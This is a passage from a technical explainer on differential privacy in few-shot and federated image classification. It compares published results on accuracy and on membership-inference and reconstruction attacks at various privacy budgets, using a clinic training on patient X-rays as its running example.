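| ResNet-50 | FiLM | 51.3 | 70.2 | 84.2 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-50 | All | 52.3 | 72.3 | 86.6 | 91.9 |
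| ViT-B | Head | 59.0 | 70.0 | 85.9 | 87.6 |
| ViT-B | FiLM | 57.2 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| ViT-B | All | 49.7 | 72.9 | 86.1 | 93.1 |

*Average precision on FLAIR in percent, from Tobaben and colleagues. The ResNet-18 results for All come from the 2022 paper that introduced FLAIR.*

Private training reduces performance most on rare labels. With ViT-B and Head, the overall score falls by less than two points, while the macro score falls by 11. A rare label appears in few users' photographs, so having 41,131 users in total doesn't improve performance on that label much.

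The best choice of layers again depends on the backbone. FiLM is clearly ahead on ResNet-18 and Head is slightly ahead on ViT-B, while All leads by one point on ResNet-50. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of one or two points mean little. FiLM and Head also reduce communication, because users send only the parameters they train. With ResNet-18, FiLM cuts the number of parameters sent per exchange from over 11 million to about 17,000.

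The FLAIR models themselves don't satisfy epsilon = 2. Tobaben and colleagues sampled 200 users per round but, following the original FLAIR paper, scaled the noise as if there had been 5,000. The noise in an average shrinks with the number of users, so they added only 1/25 as much noise to the sum of 200 updates as a real system would add to a sum of 5,000. The results reasonably estimate the accuracy that a system with 5,000 users per round could reach, but such a system would need a very large pool of willing users.

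With fewer users, privacy lowers accuracy much more. Tobaben and colleagues also divided CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images among 500 users with 100 images each. They raised epsilon to 8 to keep the noise manageable, and scaled the noise to simulate 100 users per round instead of the actual 20. ViT-B with Head reached 50.8%, compared with 84.6% without privacy, and FiLM and All did worse, at about 40%. When the guarantee covers single images, Head reaches 85.1% on the same 50,000 images at the much stricter epsilon of 1. The two training procedures differ in other ways, but their accuracies without privacy are within four points of each other, so most of the difference must come from protecting all 100 of a user's images together.

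Results on Federated EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, support the idea that the number of users matters most. The characters look nothing like the pretraining photographs, but the accuracy of ViT-B with All fell only from 80.5% to 69.7% at the same epsilon of 8. Federated EMNIST has nearly seven times as many users as the CIFAR-100 experiment, and fewer classes.

A group of hospitals training a model together would have to choose carefully whether the privacy guarantee applies to each hospital or each patient. If it treated each hospital as one user, N might be ten and the noise would overwhelm the signal, whereas protecting each patient would keep N in the hundreds or thousands.

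### What to report

Mokhtari and colleagues want researchers to report the epsilon, delta, accountant and public data for every benchmark result, and ideally to use an exact accountant. Their definition of privacy protects one entry in the dataset, so readers can infer little about patients' privacy from an epsilon for CheXpert unless the researcher also reports how many X-rays each patient contributed.

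In their draft, Near and colleagues warn that epsilons with different deltas or different units of protection can't be compared directly. They ask for the original parameters to be reported alongside any converted epsilon, so that others can redo the conversion. They also say that an epsilon of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases, and that the effect of larger values depends heavily on the situation.

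Nobody yet requires organizations to publish these details in a standard form. In *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), Howarth, Altman and colleagues proposed a public record of real deployments. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes an earlier prototype that listed each deployment's privacy parameters and protected unit. The group was still revising its proposal in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

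The clinic can report its guarantee without waiting for a standard. If it kept one scan per patient, it could state that its model has an epsilon of 1.9 at a delta of 0.00001 (μ = 0.48) for adding or removing one patient, after 100 full-dataset training steps with a noise multiplier of 21. It should also name the public backbone and state whether it chose its hyperparameters using public X-rays or its patients' scans.

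## How much protection each budget gives against membership inference

With ten images per class, training at epsilon = 1 destroys most of a model's accuracy. To judge whether the protection is worth that loss, a developer needs to know what an attacker could learn from a model trained without differential privacy. Researchers measure this by attacking models whose training sets they know. Without differential privacy, a strong attack can identify most of a few-shot model's training images while almost never mistaking other images for training images. Training at epsilon = 8 prevents nearly all of these identifications, but people disagree about whether that is private enough.

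### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership inference attack labels an image as training data if the model classifies it with high confidence. But almost any model classifies a typical picture of a cat with high confidence, whether or not it trained on that picture, so using one threshold for all images produces many false positives. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), adjusting the threshold for each image makes attacks much stronger.

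Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) used a likelihood-ratio attack called LiRA in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. To find out whether a clinic trained its model on a certain scan, the attacker trains many imitations of that model, called shadow models, on similar data, including the scan for half of them. The attacker records each shadow model's confidence p in the scan's correct label, converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a normal distribution to the values from each half. The attacker then calculates the same value for the clinic's model. If that value is much more likely under the distribution for models trained on the scan than under the other, the attacker concludes that the clinic's model was trained on it too.

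If the two distributions are accurate, no other test based only on the model's confidence in one label can identify more members at the same false-positive rate. An attack that uses more information could still do better.

Carlini and colleagues argue that overall accuracy is a poor way to judge membership inference attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else is only as accurate as a useless attack that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone, yet it destroys the privacy of the people it identifies. Overall accuracy is also misleading for the simple confidence attack. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on 25,000 images, that attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images that looked most like members.

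They therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Suppose an attacker has scans from 10,000 people, 200 of whom are in the clinic's training set. A false-positive rate of 10% would wrongly flag 980 people as members, far more than the 200 who could be flagged correctly. A rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag only about ten.

### Attacks on few-shot models

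Tobaben and colleagues ran LiRA against a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. For each setting, they drew a pool of images twice the size of one training set and trained 257 models, each on a random half of the pool. Each model served as the target once, with the other 256 as its shadow models. At ten shots, this gives about 257,000 decisions about members, enough to measure even very small true-positive rates. Because of the computation required, they limited the experiment to one backbone and to Head and FiLM.

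| Shots | Trainable layers | Epsilon = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Head | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 82.2 |
| 10 | FiLM | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.47 | 52.5 |
| 25 | Head | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 53.9 |
| 25 | FiLM | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 44.9 |
| 50 | Head | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 41.0 |
| 50 | FiLM | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 22.7 |
| 100 | Head | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 24.1 |
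| 100 | FiLM | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 7.7 |

*Percentage of training images that LiRA identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, from Tobaben and colleagues. Random guessing would identify 0.1%.*

With ten shots and no privacy, the attack identifies 82.2% of Head's training images. It identifies 1.0% at epsilon = 8 and 0.2% at epsilon = 1. On the similar VTAB-1k version of CIFAR-100, Head's accuracy on this backbone is 61.5% without privacy, 34.7% at epsilon = 8 and 4.2% at epsilon = 1. Most of the measured protection therefore comes from moving to epsilon = 8. Going from 8 to 1 loses nearly all the remaining accuracy and reduces the share of images identified by only 0.8 percentage points.

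Without differential privacy, FiLM exposes fewer training images than Head at every number of shots. Tobaben and colleagues suggest that FiLM generalizes better, so its training images stand out less. With differential privacy, the two are about equally vulnerable, so the clinic has no reason to prefer either one for protection against membership inference.

The same numbers show how plausibly a victim could deny an attacker's claim that their data was used for training. If 10% of the attacker's candidates are members, 99% of the claims against the non-private ten-shot Head are correct, compared with about 53% at epsilon = 8 and about 18% at epsilon = 1. A claim at epsilon = 8 is still real evidence of membership, although the attack correctly identifies only about one member in a hundred.

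These attacks target the fine-tuning images. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, also tried to identify the pretraining images from the fine-tuned model. Their attack scored an AUC between 95% and 99.8% on the fine-tuning images of three datasets, but about 50%, the same as guessing, on the pretraining images. They used a single shadow model and a small network, so a stronger attack might do better.

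### Measured leakage and the guaranteed limit

LiRA measures what one attack achieved, while the privacy guarantee limits what any attack can achieve. With delta included, that limit is

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

A second limit, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − false-positive rate), is lower than the first when the false-positive rate exceeds (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The next table compares the lower of the two limits with the measured results for ten shots, where delta is 0.001. It also gives the tighter limit from treating each training run as a Gaussian mechanism.

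| Epsilon | LiRA on Head | LiRA on FiLM | Limit from epsilon and delta | Approximate Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 55% | 13% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 8.2% | 99.97% | 40% |

*True-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, for CIFAR-100 with ten shots. The LiRA columns come from Tobaben and colleagues, and the limits are calculated.*

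At epsilon = 1, the limit on membership inference is so low that the quality of the attack hardly matters. At epsilon = 8, the limit given by epsilon and delta rules out almost nothing, and even the Gaussian limit is about five times what LiRA achieves. Anyone who relies on a budget of 8 is therefore relying partly on known attacks being weak.

*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) proposes a way to make such limits easier to read. The developer picks a false-positive rate, calculates the limit on the true-positive rate there, and reports the epsilon that would give the same limit. For the model with a stated epsilon of 8, the Gaussian limit of 40% corresponds to an epsilon of about 3.7 with delta at zero. The developer also has to state the chosen false-positive rate, because the reported epsilon would be about 5.1 at a rate of 0.1% and 2.1 at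 10%.

### Why more examples give some protection

Non-private models become less vulnerable as the number of examples per class grows. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) explain this with a class-mean classifier like the earlier one, but without the noise. They assume that the feature vectors in each class are normally distributed around a true class mean m.

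If an image x was one of the S training images in its class, it pulls the estimated mean towards itself and raises its own score by ⟨x, x − m⟩/S on average. The attacker has to detect this shift against the random variation from the other images, which has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√S. Dividing the shift by the variation leaves a signal proportional to 1/√S. When the signal is weak, the attack's advantage over guessing is proportional to it, so

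log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ · log S + constant,

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. This is a power law, in which quadrupling the number of examples halves the advantage. The constant is larger for images that lie far from the middle of their class, so an unusual scan is easier to detect than a typical one.

Real networks follow the law fairly closely. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues attacked non-private heads on ViT-B, fine-tuned on six datasets, and fitted the formula

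log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = β_S · log₁₀ S + β_C · log₁₀ C + β₀.

| False-positive rate | β_S (shots) | β_C (classes) | β₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.506 | 0.090 | 0.314 |
| 1% | −0.555 | 0.182 | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | −0.627 | 0.300 | −0.173 |

The simple model predicts an exponent of −0.5 for shots and zero for classes. The measured exponent for shots is close to this prediction at a false-positive rate of 10% and somewhat steeper at lower rates. Contrary to the model, extra classes make the attack easier. With 32 images per class from CIFAR-100, the attack identified 3.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when there were two classes and 21.1% when there were 64.

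The fitted formula also predicted the results for ResNet-50 and FiLM reasonably well, but it underestimates the risk for networks trained from scratch. For CIFAR-100 with 250 images per class, it predicts a true-positive rate of about 8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues' attack on a network trained from scratch reached about 28%, perhaps partly because it also used altered copies of each image.

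The formula predicts that a non-private head trained on the clinic's 200 scans (40 for each of five conditions) would expose about 11% of them, or 22 scans, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. X-rays may behave differently from the images the formula is based on, but a leak of roughly that size is a good reason not to publish a non-private model.

### Averages hide the most exposed images

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues also measured the risk to individual images, using PatchCamelyon's tissue samples. With 16,384 images per class and a false-positive rate of 10%, the true-positive rate averaged 11.8%, barely better than guessing, but was at least 77% for the most exposed image. With 65,536 images per class, the average fell to 10.5%, but the rate for the most exposed image was still at least 49%.

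The advantage against the most exposed image also falls more slowly as the dataset grows. Its fitted exponent is −0.27, so halving the advantage would take about 13 times as many examples, compared with about four times for the average. The exponent seems to get steeper on the largest datasets, which suggests that the power-law decline protects the most exposed images only once the dataset is large.

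To show how little protection dataset size alone provides, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues calculated how many examples per class a non-private two-class model would need before LiRA's success fell to the maximum that differential privacy allows at epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.00001. For the average image, the model would need 160 examples per class at a false-positive rate of 10% and 19,000 at 0.1%. For the most exposed image, it would need about seven million even at 10%. A model trained on that many examples would still not be differentially private, because a stronger attack could succeed. A model trained with differential privacy at epsilon = 1 would also be much less vulnerable to LiRA than this limit allows.

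### Reconstructing training images

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the scan already. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover a training image from the model. Maciazek and Allison (2025) showed in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* that this can work against classifiers with a frozen backbone and new final layers trained on 10 or 40 images in total. Their attacker knows the model's parameters, the training method and the kind of data, but none of the training images.

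A reconstruction counts as successful if it is about as close to a real training image as similar images in the dataset usually are to each other. A generic face or digit can pass this test by luck, so matches between reconstructions and images from an unrelated training set are also counted, as false positives.

| Dataset | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 43.1% | 5.2% |
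| CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 38.5% | 4.3% |

*Successful reconstructions at a false-positive rate of 1%, without differential privacy, from Maciazek and Allison.*

Maciazek and Allison looked for the largest DP-SGD budget that kept the attack's success rate at or below 1.5%, a level that removed most of the original detail. For MNIST, this budget was about 7.2 with ten images and 6.0 with 40, and for CIFAR-10 it was about 15.5 and 41.8. Even these loose budgets lowered accuracy by more than 30 points with ten images and slightly more than 10 points with 40. They conclude that differential privacy can't stop their attack on such small datasets without severely damaging the classifier. This conclusion is fair for ten images, which is one per class, but the attack is already much weaker at 40 images, and the clinic has 200.

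Large budgets can still prevent reconstruction because an attacker is so unlikely to recover a detailed image by chance. Suppose an attacker without the clinic's model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a close match to a particular scan. At epsilon = 8, access to the model can multiply this chance by at most 2,981, to about 0.3%, plus delta. The same factor guarantees little protection against membership inference, because membership is a yes-or-no question and a guess can easily be right without the model.

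### Is a large epsilon enough?

The argument for large budgets is that the guarantee assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker who knows every other training example. A real attacker usually knows only what kind of data the clinic has. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) formalizes privacy against this weaker attacker as "practical membership privacy". The training noise and the attacker's uncertainty about the rest of the dataset then both hide the target.

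With noisy class means, an attacker who knows the other images only has to overcome the privacy noise σ in the class sum, while one who doesn't know them faces a total standard deviation of √(σ² + s²S), where s is the spread of scores within the class. With the earlier values and 40 shots, this uncertainty about the other images lowers the attacker's signal-to-noise ratio by about 31% at epsilon = 8, but by only 1% at epsilon = 1. With 5,000 shots at epsilon = 8, it lowers the ratio by more than 90%.

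The argument is strongest for large datasets and weakest for the small ones used in few-shot training. With a single training example, an attacker has no other examples to be uncertain about, so practical membership privacy is identical to ordinary differential privacy under the 2024 paper's definition.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to think that published attack results overstate the risk. Researchers usually choose the attack's threshold using the target model's true membership list, which a real attacker doesn't have. They also often assume that half the candidates are members. When Jebreel and colleagues set thresholds from shadow models and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, many more of the images flagged as members were not members. Standard measures against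 overfitting weakened the attack considerably, and transfer learning weakened it further. At very low false-positive rates, repeated runs also flagged quite different sets of images.

These findings don't apply directly to clinical data, because the study's image datasets have far more examples. Jebreel and colleagues found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of the loss on new images to the loss on training images. This ratio is high for non-private few-shot models, because they fit their training images almost perfectly.

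The main objection to large budgets is that a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on non-private fine-tuned models. LiRA was the strongest in most settings, but on PatchCamelyon with many examples per class, an attack that uses the model's parameters and every other training record did considerably better. An attacker with that information doesn't face the uncertainty that produces the power law. Differential privacy assumes roughly this kind of attacker, and one could exist in practice if, for example, a hospital contributed all but a few of the scans. Earlier, *Stolen Memories* (2019) had tested privately trained models against an attack that uses a model's internals, and warned that developers can't take the practical benefits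 of a large epsilon for granted.

The guarantee also applies to each person, whereas the measured rates for private models are averages. LiRA identifies about 1% of members on average at epsilon = 8, but a few patients could be much more exposed. For ten shots and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the Gaussian calculation limits the chance of identifying any single member's image to about 0.3% at epsilon = 1, 0.8% at epsilon = 2, 3% at epsilon = 4 and 16% at epsilon = 8. Lowering epsilon from 8 to 4 therefore strengthens the guarantee for the most exposed patient far more than the average attack results suggest.

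The evidence supports using a budget of 8 when the alternative is to publish a non-private model, which would give much weaker protection. That budget is harder to defend when identifying someone in the training data would reveal a diagnosis, as it would for the clinic's patients. The clinic can test its intended budget by using it to train models on 40 public X-rays per condition and then attacking those models. If the attack identifies some images much more often than the rest, the budget is too large for patients with similarly unusual scans. If it identifies none, the clinic can still rely only on the formal limit for protection against a better attack.
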